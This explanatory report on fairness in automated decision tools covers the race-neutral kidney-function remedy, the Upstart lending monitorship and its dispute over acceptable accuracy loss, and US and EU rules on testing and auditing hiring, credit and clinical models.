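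Almost as many patients missed out on extra waiting time because of missing records as received it under the policy. To qualify, a patient needed an old laboratory report with an eGFR above 20 that falls to 20 or less when recalculated without the race term, according to a sample letter from the Organ Donation Alliance (2023). *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026) reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings nationally received extra time in roughly the first year, and that the share varied between centres. Jesse Schold, who led that research, suggests that patients with better access to care probably had more old test results. If so, the policy did least for people who had received the least care. It also didn't help people whose doctors never referred them for a transplant.

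The network later tightened the rules. Since September 2025, programmes have had to record how they confirm a candidate's race and where they search for records, and to tell every candidate whether the programme applied for extra time on their behalf (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*).

### Objections to the remedy

Some people object to any transplant rule that considers race. A critic quoted in Fox News' *RFK Jr. calls for reforms to organ donation system practices* said that a different federal kidney rule "treats race as a substitute for medical judgment". The objection has less force against restored waiting time, because a patient also needs a laboratory result showing that the old equation delayed them. Candidates registered as another race don't qualify, since the race term never raised their results. But doctors may have applied the term to people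 of mixed background whom the register lists differently. Commenters on the 2025 rules raised this concern, but the network let each programme decide how to confirm race.

The study found no clear drop in transplants for other candidates, who could have received fewer when some Black candidates moved up the queue. Its estimate for them was a rise of 0.6 transplants per 1,000 listings, too small to distinguish from no change. If the whole increase for Black candidates had come from these other candidates, they would have lost about 2.4 per 1,000. A large loss is therefore unlikely, but some may still have waited longer.

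Other critics think the remedy came too late or gave too little. Dexter Welch, a Black man with kidney failure, alleges in a lawsuit that a multiplier of about 1.21 delayed his placement on the list (summarised in Midpage, 2025). In February 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles was considering whether a similar case could proceed as a class action (Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit*, 2026). UNOS, the organisation that has run the network, argues that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores (Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*).

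Employers and lenders rarely attempt this kind of restoration. When Earnest stopped using the cohort default rate in 2017, the change could affect decisions on later applications, but it did not reopen those the company had already refused.

### Controlling updates

Any repair can introduce a new fault, so a careful owner tests the new model before it affects anyone. In a *shadow run*, the old model keeps making the decisions while the new one scores the same people in the background. Suppose that, of 1,000 applicants, 480 would be approved by both models, 60 only by the old one and 40 only by the new one. The totals, 540 and 520, differ by only 20, but 100 people would get a different decision. If 45 of the 60 who lose out belong to a group that makes up a fifth of applicants, the update would lower that group's approval rate more than other applicants'.

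A shadow run can't show whether the 40 applicants approved only by the new model would repay, because the old model still makes the decisions and refuses them. The owner can find out by using the new model on a small, randomly chosen share of cases before releasing it fully.

*Rollback* means returning to the previous version. It works only if the owner has kept that version, its cut-off and its data feeds in working order, and has decided beforehand what result would trigger the switch. If drift was the reason for the update, the old model may be no safer than the new one. In that case the owner has to withdraw the tool and let staff decide without it, as happened with the sepsis tool whose alerts surged early in the pandemic. This is hard to do at short notice if staff at the hospital or lender have lost the skills to decide without the tool.

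The owner should also record which version scored each person, the inputs, the score, the cut-off and the decision. The 104 kidney patients without old laboratory reports lost their chance of credit for extra waiting time because nobody could reconstruct how the equation had affected their results. A lender that overwrote its old model and scores could not identify the people it had wrongly refused, even if it wanted to make them a new offer.

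In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve in advance some updates to software that counts as a medical device. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. A plan might allow a company to retrain a scan-reading model on images from new machines, provided that sensitivity stays above a stated level for both men and women. The company can then make that change without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs one. The FDA reviews the plan and not each updated model, so if the plan doesn't require the company to test results for a particular group, an update could make the model less accurate for that group without breaching the plan.

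## Searching for an equally useful model with smaller gaps

If a developer trains a model a thousand times with slightly different inputs and settings, many of the resulting models will usually predict about equally well but select different people. A lender or employer can therefore sometimes narrow a gap between groups by switching to another of these models, without adjusting scores or cut-offs by group.

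### Why near-equal models select different people

Accuracy is an average over everyone, so two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*. In an invented example, a lender has 500 applicants from each group, and 400 in each group would repay.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: good borrowers refused | 20 | 40 |
| Group A: defaulters approved | 50 | 30 |
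| Group A: approval rate | 86% | 78% |
| Group B: good borrowers refused | 60 | 40 |
| Group B: defaulters approved | 10 | 30 |
| Group B: approval rate | 70% | 78% |
| Total mistakes | 140 | 140 |

Each model refuses 80 good borrowers and approves 60 defaulters, so the lender earns the same with either model if the loans are alike. But the adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 0.81 with Model X and 1 with Model Y. Model X might rely on length of credit history and Model Y on rent payments, two measures that predict default equally well overall.

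Switching to Model Y means refusing 20 more good borrowers in Group A. These borrowers could fairly complain that another model would have approved them, and *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) cites researchers' concerns about this arbitrariness. But the 20 extra good borrowers Model X refuses in Group B could make the same complaint.

A perfectly accurate lending model would approve every applicant who will repay and no one else. Its approval gap between groups would equal the difference in their repayment rates, and narrowing that gap would introduce errors. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) worked out which combinations of accuracy and approval gap are possible for given group sizes and outcome rates. They found that models with smaller gaps exist in most reasonable settings. That result applies to a fixed population,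 but a developer has to find such a model before knowing who will repay.

### How a search works

The simplest search is *drop-one* analysis, in which the developer retrains the model without one input, checks its accuracy and gap, and repeats this for each of the other inputs. With 20 inputs, this tests 20 of more than a million possible combinations. It can also miss improvements when two inputs carry the same information, because removing either one changes little, even if removing both would narrow the gap.

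In a more thorough search, the developer changes many inputs at once, along with training settings such as the limit on the model's complexity. The developer plots every candidate model by accuracy and gap, and discards any that another candidate beats on both. The rest form a curve from the most accurate model to the one with the smallest gap, and someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

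Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 people (lenders' staff, regulators and outside specialists) about how this search works in practice. Most of those who described a search used drop-one analysis. A few described training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

Many lenders also keep data on race and sex away from the people who build the models, because they fear using it would be disparate treatment. One engineer described being told to change a model without being allowed to see the test results. Another lender gives its developers a tool that estimates bias, but limits how often they can run it so they cannot work out the group data by trial and error.

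### How the Upstart monitorship began

The most detailed public account of such a search comes from the monitorship of Upstart, an online lending platform. The monitorship began with a dispute about how a borrower's college affected the price of a loan. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, published loan quotes from Upstart's website for a 24-year-old New Yorker borrowing $30,000, changing only the college. Compared with a graduate of New York University, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would pay $3,499 more over the life of the loan, and a graduate of New Mexico State, which has many Hispanic students, would pay $1,724 more.

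Upstart replied that its model and the test applicant's credit report had both changed over the two and a half months of testing, and that these changes explained about half of the differences. The Center disagreed, according to Relman Colfax.

Upstart then told a group of senators that it sorted colleges into categories by their incoming students' average test scores. The eight categories covered roughly 2,700 colleges, and more than 95% of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half of the ranking. The Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, objected that racial gaps in test scores would carry over into lending.

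Upstart stopped using test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. Suppose graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of all other colleges earn $50,000. If one of these colleges has graduates who earn $44,000, it is 10% above its group's average, so Upstart would treat it like a college outside the group whose graduates earn $55,000. The adjustment left out many Hispanic-serving institutions, because the federal definition requires only 25% Hispanic students.

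On 1 December 2020, Upstart and the two organisations appointed Relman Colfax to test the lending model. The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), was to last two years from the first periodic report, and Upstart agreed to adopt Relman Colfax's recommendations during that time. Relman Colfax began testing after Upstart had changed its use of college data and did not test the earlier version, so its results do not measure how much the change helped.

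### Looking for proxies

The monitor looked for proxies by training simple models to predict borrowers' race, sex and age from Upstart's inputs. It used the *F1 score* to compare these predictions with guesses based only on the size of each group. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model identifies most members of a group and most of the people it identifies belong to that group.

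| Characteristic | F1 score from group sizes alone | Best F1 score from Upstart's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Race or national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

The monitor judged the improvements for race and sex too small to matter, and no single input stood out as a predictor of either. The race labels were estimated from surnames and addresses, and errors in them could have made race look harder to predict than it is.

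Age was different because inputs such as the year of an applicant's last degree predict it well. Relman Colfax therefore trained Upstart's model on younger borrowers alone and on older borrowers alone, with and without the inputs that best predicted age. Those inputs improved at least one of the models, so they were useful beyond serving as a substitute for age. Upstart also agreed to cap some of these inputs more tightly. If a lender caps length of credit history at ten years, for example, the model cannot distinguish a 45-year-old with 20 years of credit from a 70-year-old with 45.

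As noted earlier, these tests could not detect proxies that form inside the model when inputs combine.

### The approval gap and the conditions for an alternative

The approval gap for Black applicants described earlier, with an AIR below the monitor's threshold of 0.90, appeared in early 2021 and again in early 2022. Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Despite the parties' joint statement, published by Protect Borrowers, Black, Hispanic and female applicants also received somewhat higher loan rates, but the differences were too small to meet the monitor's threshold.

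Relman Colfax chose a threshold of 0.90 instead of the usual 0.80 partly because many lenders already used it. Lenders can also change an automated model and measure the effect fairly precisely, which is much harder with most hiring tests, so it makes sense to search for an alternative model even when the gap is smaller.

A threshold also prevents trivial side effects from blocking a large improvement. In the monitor's example, an alternative model raises Black applicants' AIR from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers women's from 0.99 to 0.98. Without a threshold, the lender might have to reject that model because of the slight drop for women.

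An alternative had to meet five conditions:

- Its performance could not be meaningfully worse than the existing model's.
- It had to pass the lender's normal checks on new models.
- It could not create a new gap, for any other protected group, that was both statistically significant and beyond the monitor's thresholds.
- It could not significantly widen another group's gap that was already beyond them.
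- It could not narrow one group's gap by making predictions meaningfully less accurate for another.

If several models qualified, the monitor might choose the one that came closest overall to giving protected groups the same approval rates as others.

### What the alternatives would have gained and cost

The monitor searched through combinations of inputs and training settings and focused on two of the resulting models. It measured their approval gaps on 100,000 applicants from early 2021. Upstart measured accuracy with a confidential error score that covered both default and early repayment, where a lower score was better.

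| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Their annual return, in percentage points | −0.45 | −1.27 |

Both models raised approval rates for Black applicants and significantly improved their AIR. Model 4 raised the AIR to at least 0.90 for every tested group. The public report omits the AIRs themselves to protect Upstart's commercial information, so outsiders cannot weigh the size of the improvement against its drawbacks.

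Upstart earns a fee for each accepted loan, so it would have gained directly, while the banks and investors who fund the loans would have earned less. If returns disappointed investors for long enough, they could take their money elsewhere.

The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, so any departure from them appears to reduce profit. The monitor checked borrowers from 2017 and early 2018 and found that the existing model and both alternatives had predicted too many defaults. Model 4's predictions were the closest. The estimates also leave out applicants whom Upstart refused but who would have repaid.

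Model 2 was about as good as the existing model at identifying people who would default. Model 4 wrongly flagged fewer people who would repay but missed more who would default, and loans that borrowers can't afford can harm them. Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor also hadn't checked whether Model 2 met the fifth condition, which concerns accuracy for other groups.

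### Two tests of the same loss

The parties could not agree on what counts as "meaningfully worse". Both used *cross-validation*, which divides past borrowers into equal parts called folds. The developer trains the model on all but one fold, measures its error on the fold left out, and repeats this until every fold has been left out once.

The average error is uncertain because the error varies from fold to fold. The monitor calculated the standard error of the average, the amount by which it would typically change with different folds, as 10 points. The monitor accepted any alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points worse. Upstart instead compared the two models on each fold and tested whether the alternative was reliably worse.

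In this invented example, the alternative is 3 points worse on every fold.

| Fold | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 473 | 3 |
| 2 | 490 | 493 | 3 |
| 3 | 500 | 503 | 3 |
| 4 | 510 | 513 | 3 |
| 5 | 530 | 533 | 3 |
| Average | 500 | 503 | 3 |

The existing model's errors have a standard deviation of 22.4, and dividing by the square root of 5 gives a standard error of 10. The monitor would accept any model with an error of up to 510, so the alternative passes easily. Upstart would reject it because it did worse than the existing model in all five comparisons. The five differences would be statistically significant even if they ranged from only 1 to 5 points.

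The results conflict because some folds contain borrowers who are harder to predict, which raises both models' errors. Upstart's comparison cancels out that shared variation, while the monitor's test treats it as a measure of how much error the business can tolerate.

### The arguments on each side

Upstart's method is the better test of whether one model is less accurate than another. The company also argued that small losses of accuracy matter more to it than to a traditional bank, because it depends on lenders and investors who pay for accurate predictions. It normally expected a new model to improve the error score by at least 1 point to justify the cost of an update, but Model 2 was 4.8 points worse. Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, said in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* that bank regulators had given no sign of accepting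 less accurate predictions of default.

The monitor's best argument was that a difference in performance between two models can be real but too small to matter once a model is in use. The monitor trained two simplified models on loans made before December 2018, one of them designed to have a smaller gap for Black borrowers. That model performed 8.9 points worse than the other on different loans from the same period. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse overall and did better on two of the five groups of loans.

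This is limited evidence that an advantage seen during development can disappear when conditions change. The test covered one quarter and only loans that Upstart had approved. The monitor had also used data up to early 2021 to decide which inputs to remove, so data from the test period indirectly influenced the alternative model. The monitor could not tell whether this affected the result.

Relman Colfax also warned that if lenders could reject an alternative over any loss in performance, they would rarely or never adopt one. Developers choose the existing model because it has the best score, so most alternatives will score at least slightly worse. The monitor thought a court could well accept its approach, since the test in federal lending guidance at the time was whether another method could "reasonably" meet the business need as well. It acknowledged that a court might instead agree with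 Upstart.

Upstart's rule effectively sets the acceptable loss at zero, which is a value choice as well as a statistical one. But the monitor's limit has an odd basis too, because it depends on how many folds the lender uses. The monitor calculated that using 15 folds would lower its limit from 10 points to about 5, although it considered that figure too narrow because the folds overlapped. A 7-point loss would be within the first limit but over the second, even though the harm to the business would be the same.

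A lender could avoid both problems by setting a limit in advance on the loss it will accept, then comparing the models fold by fold to check that the loss is below that limit. The alternative in the table would pass with a limit of 5 points and fail with a limit of 2. The lender would have to justify the limit, preferably in money, but others could see and challenge its reasoning.

### How the monitorship ended

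The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point. Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and improved testing before every update. It also developed its own search method, which uses a second model to detect gaps during training. To limit costs, it planned to use this method mainly when an AIR was below 0.80, and an older method when it was between 0.80 and 0.90. Upstart said its approach could substantially reduce gaps, but the monitor did not verify this.

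Upstart also proposed a programme that would offer lower rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood. Federal law allows such programmes under certain conditions. The monitor and the two organisations decided they could not collaborate on it or endorse it.

### How much accuracy other lenders will give up

Like Upstart and its monitor, other lenders disagree about how much worse an alternative model may perform. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes three common limits. Some lenders accept an alternative within one or two percentage points of the existing model, and some accept one within the existing model's margin of uncertainty, much as the monitor did. Others accept any alternative that performs better than an earlier version of their own system.

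Black and colleagues also heard of several companies that allow no loss of performance. One interviewee had worked with developers who argued that a difference of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Yet lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% to 5% through drift before they retrain it. It is hard to see why a lender that considers a 3% loss from drift harmless should reject a model with a smaller gap over the same loss. One possible reason is that the alternative will also drift, adding to the initial loss.

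Business executives usually make the final decision and can reject the fair-lending team's advice. One bank often skips the statistical tests for models that use ordinary credit data, partly because its staff are not sure what they would change. The interviews did not cover small lenders and are not a representative sample, so they are better evidence of the range of practices than of how common each one is.

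### Whether gains last and whether developers can find them

A search can produce an improvement that exists only in the data used to find it. If a developer trains 1,000 candidate models that all have a true AIR of 0.80, and chance independently moves each measured figure by about 0.02, the best model will appear to have an AIR of about 0.86. The developer can avoid this mistake by measuring the chosen model again on people whose data was not used in the search.

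Laufer and colleagues give the extreme example of a rule that selects exactly the people in the old records who repaid, but selects everyone in a later set of applicants. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old records and have no gap on the later ones, yet it would be useless to a lender. Researchers use the term *D-hacking* for misleading fairness claims based on training data.

This makes alternatives hard to judge in court, where there may be no unseen data left to test them on. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court should estimate how a proposed model would perform on new people, and ask whether the model is reasonable compared with the original. A very complicated model deserves more suspicion, because it can memorise individual cases.

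They also proved that finding a model with a smaller gap at a given level of performance is *NP-hard* in general, which means no known method can guarantee an answer in reasonable time for every large problem. But they argue that this should rarely excuse a developer from searching, because a good alternative need not be the best possible one. When they generated models at random, some had smaller gaps on new data, sometimes with no loss of performance. This shows that a fairly simple search can work, but not how often it would work for tools in use.

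*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes an argument that companies should search for models with smaller gaps before anyone sues them. If many models are equally accurate, a company cannot call its model's gap necessary until it has looked for a smaller one. Developers are also better placed to search than outsiders, who may still be testing one version when the company releases the next, as happened with Upstart.

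A company may still have reasons not to search for a model with smaller gaps. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal requirement can create legal risk, presumably because it leaves a record of problems the company knew about. Lenders' staff said they searched mainly because federal examiners expected it, and they worried less about private lawsuits.

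## Legal duties to test and monitor

Pressure from examiners had led lenders to search for models with smaller gaps between demographic groups. Two federal decisions in 2026, one on discrimination law and the other on how banks manage their models, weakened that pressure. Few other laws require regular testing of outcomes by group.

| Who is covered | What they must do, and how often | What becomes public | Who checks |
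|---|---|---|---|
| Employers using automated hiring tools in New York City | Have an independent auditor compare selection rates every year | A summary of the results | The city's consumer and worker agency |
| US banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | Monitor models as often as the bank thinks fit (advice, not a duty) | Nothing | Federal bank examiners |
| US health providers with federal funding | Make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce discrimination risks, with no set test | Nothing | The federal health department |
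| Sellers of high-risk tools in the EU, once the duties apply | Test before sale and monitor throughout use | An entry in an EU database for hiring and credit tools | Mostly the seller, then national authorities |

### The 2026 lending rule

In April 2025 President Trump signed executive order 14281, which made it US policy to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a statute, so the agencies turned to their own regulations.

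The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the 1974 law against discrimination in lending. Since 1977 that regulation had included an "effects test", the lending term for disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes the test and adds a statement that the Act does not provide for one. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

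The Bureau's argument starts with the wording of the Act, which forbids lenders to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other characteristics. The employment law behind *Griggs* also forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act also forbids a seller or landlord to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. In later cases the Supreme Court treated those phrases, which describe results rather than motives, as grounds for allowing disparate-impact claims, but the lending law contains no such phrase.

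Critics reasonably answer that another part of the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in home loans and similar transactions, has no phrase about results either, yet the Supreme Court held in the Texas housing case that it covers disparate impact. The Bureau replies that the same part of the Act exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, an exemption that would be pointless if only deliberate discrimination were illegal. The lending law's exemptions instead protect conduct such as asking about marital status, which would otherwise be disparate treatment. But the Bureau acknowledges in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption long after the original ban. Its reading also means that two similarly worded bans on discrimination that both apply to mortgages have different meanings.

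The two sides also disagree about what Congress intended. When Congress extended the lending law to race in 1976, a Senate committee reported that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs* as a guide. The Bureau considers this insufficient because the Act itself does not mention effects, although it accepts that the report would matter more if the Act's wording were ambiguous. Critics also note that the Act lets courts set punitive damages partly by how far a violation "was intentional", which suggests that some violations are not. The Bureau answers that the phrase may only distinguish degrees of intent, such as recklessness and malice.

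The Supreme Court has never decided whether the lending law covers disparate impact. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does and two have assumed so without deciding, but none analysed the text closely. Under a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concludes that it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading.

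In the meantime, the Act protects a lender that follows an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down.

### What lenders and employers can still be sued for

The new regulation still forbids a lender from designing or applying a neutral-looking criterion as a proxy with the intention of helping or harming people because of a protected characteristic. Under the Bureau's reading, an applicant to the postcode lender would need evidence that the lender chose postcode, or kept using it, because of what it revealed about group membership. Showing that the tool selected 80% of one group and 20% of the other would not be enough to win. An applicant who knows only that the lender refused them will rarely have evidence of the lender's reasons.

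Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and many states have similar laws, so Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis. A state can also use its consumer protection law, as Massachusetts did in the Earnest settlement. In employment, the statutes that support disparate-impact claims by race, sex and age are unchanged. The executive order affects which cases federal agencies pursue, but applicants can sue on their own, as in *Mobley v. Workday*.

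One commenter on the rule predicted that banks would keep their testing programmes largely unchanged, because state officials and private plaintiffs could still sue. This prediction is most plausible for large mortgage lenders. A company that makes only car or personal loans in a state without its own disparate-impact law now has much less legal reason to test.

Lenders also asked the Bureau to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' race to compare outcomes. It declined, saying that the answer would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has no authority over other discrimination laws. The refusal does not make such testing illegal, but a cautious lawyer could read another part of the rule as a warning. There the Bureau argues that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to analyse their policies by group and then balance outcomes by race, which it thinks may be unconstitutional.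 Critics replied that the Bureau gave no examples of lenders doing this, and that approving one creditworthy borrower does not require refusing another.

### The court challenges

Two nonprofits and two companies sued the Bureau in Washington on 27 May 2026. In National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), they argue that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent interpretation by Congress, regulators and courts. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) identifies the companies as BLDS, which does statistical analysis for banks and other clients, and SolasAI, a software developer. Both companies are fair-lending consultancies, so they stand to lose business if lenders test less.

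The plaintiffs also claim that the Bureau broke the procedures for making regulations. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports that they also argue the rule is invalid because of how the Bureau's acting director was appointed. A court that accepted this argument could strike down the rule without deciding what the lending law means.

The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, which could have suspended the rule while the case continued. Judge Howell set deadlines for written arguments that began on 29 September and run into December 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

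A second lawsuit began in Massachusetts on 29 October. The plaintiffs are the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development organisations (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Both lawsuits also challenge the rule's new limits on special purpose credit programmes. These programmes let lenders offer disadvantaged groups better terms, as Upstart had proposed to do.

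### Bank guidance on models

US bank regulators were issuing guidance on managing models long before the current arguments about AI. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that a bank normally test a model before first using it, then keep checking whether it performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. The bank should compare predictions with actual outcomes, and consider recalibrating or rebuilding the model when its error exceeds the bank's limits. If a vendor keeps its code secret, the bank should still monitor the results.

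The guidance does not call for banks to make these comparisons by race, sex or age. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and a model can harm a small group at little cost to the bank. Suppose a bank with $30 billion in assets wrongly refuses 200 borrowers from a group and would have earned $1,000 on each. It loses $200,000, which it might never notice. Comparing predictions with outcomes would not reveal the loss either, because the refused borrowers have no repayment records.

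The guidance's definition of a model also excludes fixed rules that are not based on statistical theory. It probably would not cover Earnest's automatic rejection of applicants without citizenship or a green card, although that rule affected those applicants more than any score could. The guidance does not cover generative AI either, so a bank that asked a language model to judge loan applications would have only general principles to follow.

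The guidance sets no frequency for monitoring, and the regulators expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is unenforceable, and OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time, and announced that the regulators would soon seek public comment on banks' use of AI.

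### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use an automated hiring or promotion tool to have it independently audited every year, to post the results publicly and to notify candidates that they use it, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The city can fine employers that don't comply.

The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool makes yes-or-no decisions, this is the adverse impact ratio, with the group selected most often as the comparison. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the sample median.

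An audit that compares how many people in each group score above the median can miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 from each group score above the median. The published audit would show an impact ratio of 1, meaning the groups have equal rates. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them come from Group A, applicants from Group B are one-ninth as likely to get an interview as those from Group A.

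The law also leaves out age and disability, two of the characteristics at issue in the Workday case. An auditor may exclude a group that supplies less than 2% of the data, and does not have to check whether high scorers do the job well. Local Law 144 sets no passing mark for the audit, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although the figure might help a rejected applicant to sue under another one.

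### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. None had been proved, and one company could account for more than one of them, but the difference is too large to blame on a few borderline cases.

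The department had the most trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). This is a weakness in the law as well as in its enforcement. An inspector who looks only at websites cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has one that the law does not cover. The law applies only to tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers initially decide whether theirs does.

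Complaints are a poor substitute for inspections because applicants often don't know that software screened them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's office also found problems in how the department handled the complaints it received, and called enforcement "ineffective".

According to DCI Consulting, the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and the city committed to most of them. In January 2026, DLA Piper warned employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. A more useful sign of change would be a second, similar review in which the city's inspectors and outside auditors found roughly the same number of problems.

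### Other states, health care and the EU

Illinois and California have relied more on liability than on compulsory audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Employers must tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, but they don't have to test it.

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years. This requirement may matter as much as a duty to audit, because nobody can measure past gaps between demographic groups without records. The regulations don't require bias tests, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its tool and how it responded to the results. Under separate California privacy rules, businesses have until 1 January 2027 to start telling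 people about certain automated decisions and, in many cases, letting them opt out.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that called for yearly discrimination reviews of high-risk tools. It was due to start in February 2026, but legislators changed the date beforehand, so organisations there need to check which text and date now apply. A 2025 amendment to Connecticut's consumer privacy law requires impact assessments from summer 2026 for profiling used in significant decisions about consumers.

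The main US rule on clinical tools is a 2024 regulation under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money. The regulation required providers, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The tool that ranked patients by cost would be covered because it used age and sex. Providers would not have to identify a tool that used only past bills and diagnoses, even though it could produce the same racial gap, but the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

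The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes tools for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage as high-risk, along with many medical devices that contain AI. The seller must examine its training data for bias, test the tool, report serious incidents to the authorities and have a plan for *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting evidence about how the tool performs throughout its use. The employer, bank or hospital that uses the tool must also monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the seller about risks. For hiring and credit tools, the seller generally certifies its own compliance, without an independent auditor like the one New York requires.

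The Act originally applied these duties to hiring and credit tools from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards that sellers need were late.

### One test, yearly audits or continuous monitoring

A single test before launch costs the least and can catch a bad target or a proxy before the tool harms anyone, but it cannot catch drift. A yearly audit can catch drift, but slowly. If a data feed fails the day after an audit, an employer that screens 1,000 people a month will score about 12,000 people before the next audit. A monthly check of selection rates could reveal a large gap after the first 1,000 people.

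Frequent checks are less useful when a tool scores few people. An employer with 20 applicants a month cannot learn much from a monthly comparison, and would mostly be investigating differences due to chance. A yearly audit that combines several years of records would be more informative. Error rates also can't be calculated until outcomes are known, however often the law requires a report. It would make sense to tie the frequency of testing to the number of people scored, and to add tests after a model update or a change in the market. The Earnest settlement does some of this by combining yearly tests with specified triggers.

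Opponents of compulsory testing argue that the cost discourages useful tools. The CFPB makes a similar argument about disparate-impact liability, which it says may burden AI developers and lenders and so prevent models from expanding access to credit. The burden is heaviest for small organisations because much of an audit's cost is fixed. A $20,000 audit works out to 20 cents per applicant for an employer with 100,000 applicants and $100 per applicant for one with 200. Employers could share the cost by using a vendor's audit of all its customers, but the pymetrics data showed that pooled results can hide gaps in individual jobs.

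Once an organisation has set up its records, recalculating selection rates every month costs very little, and most of the expense of continuous monitoring comes from investigating alarms. Cost is therefore a stronger objection to outside audits of small employers than to a duty to keep records and count outcomes.

New York provides the best evidence on whether employers and the city followed the law, but the Comptroller did not measure whether audits narrowed any gap in hiring. New York's experience does show that a yearly deadline achieves little if inspectors cannot find the employers that ignore it. A public register of every employer that uses a screening tool would help inspectors find them, and would cost each employer far less than an audit.
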